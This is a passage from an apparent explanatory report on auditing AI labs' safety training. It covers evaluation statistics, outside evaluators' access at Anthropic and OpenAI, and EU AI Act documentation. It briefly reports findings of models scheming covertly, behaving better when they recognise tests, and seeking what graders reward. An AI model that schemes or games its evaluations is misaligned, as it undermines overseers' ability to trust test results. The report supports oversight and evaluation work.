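The auditor also needs the safety-training data, to check that it does not contain the test scenarios or close copies of them. The reward code and the intervention log are needed too, to find out whether the laboratory rewarded honest-looking reasoning or repeatedly changed the training until the model passed the tests. Any of these problems would make a good test result nearly worthless as evidence, though it would not prove that the model is deceptive.

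The claim that a safety stage "removes" deception is hard to justify. If the auditor finds no deception in 1,000 independent conversations, the model's rate in conversations of that kind is probably below about 0.3%, but this is evidence about only one model. If the laboratory repeats the safety stage with five seeds and all five models pass, the method could still fail in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 runs, all passing, and few laboratories would agree to that many.

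Past results also suggest what the auditor is likely to find. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises a 2025 study with OpenAI of a training method meant to prevent scheming. The training significantly reduced covert misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. The models' growing ability to recognise tests complicated the results, because the reduction could partly reflect models behaving better when they recognised they were being tested. Later work by Apollo Research found that reinforcement learning on production models made them more inclined to seek whatever they believed their grader rewarded. This is a reason to test the final model as well as the model produced by the safety stage.

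If the model passes every test in the table, the auditor could report that the safety stage greatly reduces measured deception in this model and has done so in every rerun so far. That finding would be useful but narrower than the laboratory's claim.

### What evaluators can see at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). A few days later, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a second group of evaluators and said such access would let them watch models develop during training. It also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

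Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks. They have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

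METR's largest published assessment so far, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, had broader redaction terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

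METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the material could accelerate other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning themselves. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for a second evaluator to see it.

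### What evaluators can see at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors may get model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff, depending on what an assessment needs.

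Apollo Research's assessment comes closest to an audit of a training procedure. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. One of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the people who control them. OpenAI has promised them selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of the changes it made during training, and compute for independent tests. METR will use samples of checkpoints and transcripts to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and can choose its own experiments within agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

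Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail on the conditions of outside review. The nonprofit has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the unredacted report. Transluce calls the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-level access.

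| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can they inspect training code? | They have many internal tools, and Amodei's pledge covers training pipelines | Yes, if OpenAI agrees that the assessment needs it |
| Can they rerun the training? | No announced right | No announced right |
| Who can ask for redactions? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who publishes the findings? | METR | The assessors, after OpenAI has reviewed the text |

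Permission to read code or test a checkpoint does not include permission to train a model. Apollo Research's compute is for independent testing, and METR uses its experiments at OpenAI to try to provoke bad behaviour in existing models. An assessor who wanted to rerun a safety stage would have to negotiate permission.

OpenAI's publication rules also bar Apollo Research from publishing something it learned only from an employee, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Apollo Research may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence behind a finding, but it cannot demand a redaction merely because the finding is unfavourable.

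### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign the code fill in a standard form for each model, keep it up to date, and save old versions for ten years after the model's release.

On the form, developers describe the main stages of training, the methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise. They also describe the type and origin of the training data, how they obtained and selected it, and how much computation and energy the training used. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this information, but the public has no general right to see it. For the most capable models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, developers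 must also send the AI Office a safety report that includes a description of how they trained the model and how it differs from their earlier ones.

These duties produce documents, the weakest evidence in the table of substitutes. A developer could fill in the form truthfully without knowing that its reward code was reading the chain of thought. The act goes further than the code of practice by letting the European Commission evaluate a model and request access to it, including source code, but the provision does not mention repeating the training.

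### How much access is enough

The laboratories' main argument for limits is that some information is dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. A leaked training method could also speed up a less careful competitor, harming safety as well as profits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI set out for assessors in September 2026 include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit, if it has a fixed end.

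Auditors reply that other industries already manage such risks. Apollo Research points to financial auditors who see market-moving information, chip factories that handle competing customers' designs, and security firms with access to critical code. It argues that developers have little commercial reason to look for faults that users would never notice, and that outsiders have little reason to believe a developer who reports finding none. Audits during training need not delay a release, because they can run while the training continues.

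Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the laboratories' claims are ready for an audit. Companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. If Cotra is right, an auditor with full access would still first need a written definition and limit, as in the deception example.

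Critics of the current programmes worry more about power than about methods. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who consider OpenAI's programme far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to offer it. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which suggests that it is willing to contradict the company. Removing Anthropic's ability to revoke that authority would take a law or a contract that the company cannot cancel.

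Secrecy justifies refusing some kinds of access more than others. An auditor who reads training data and reward code learns much that a competitor would want to know. The auditor would learn much less by choosing the seeds and held-out inputs for a supervised rerun and testing the resulting models, although someone trustworthy would still have to inspect the code. A laboratory could start with the safety stage of a model it has already replaced, because the secrets of an old run are worth less to competitors. Apollo Research proposes a similar approach for inspections of training data.
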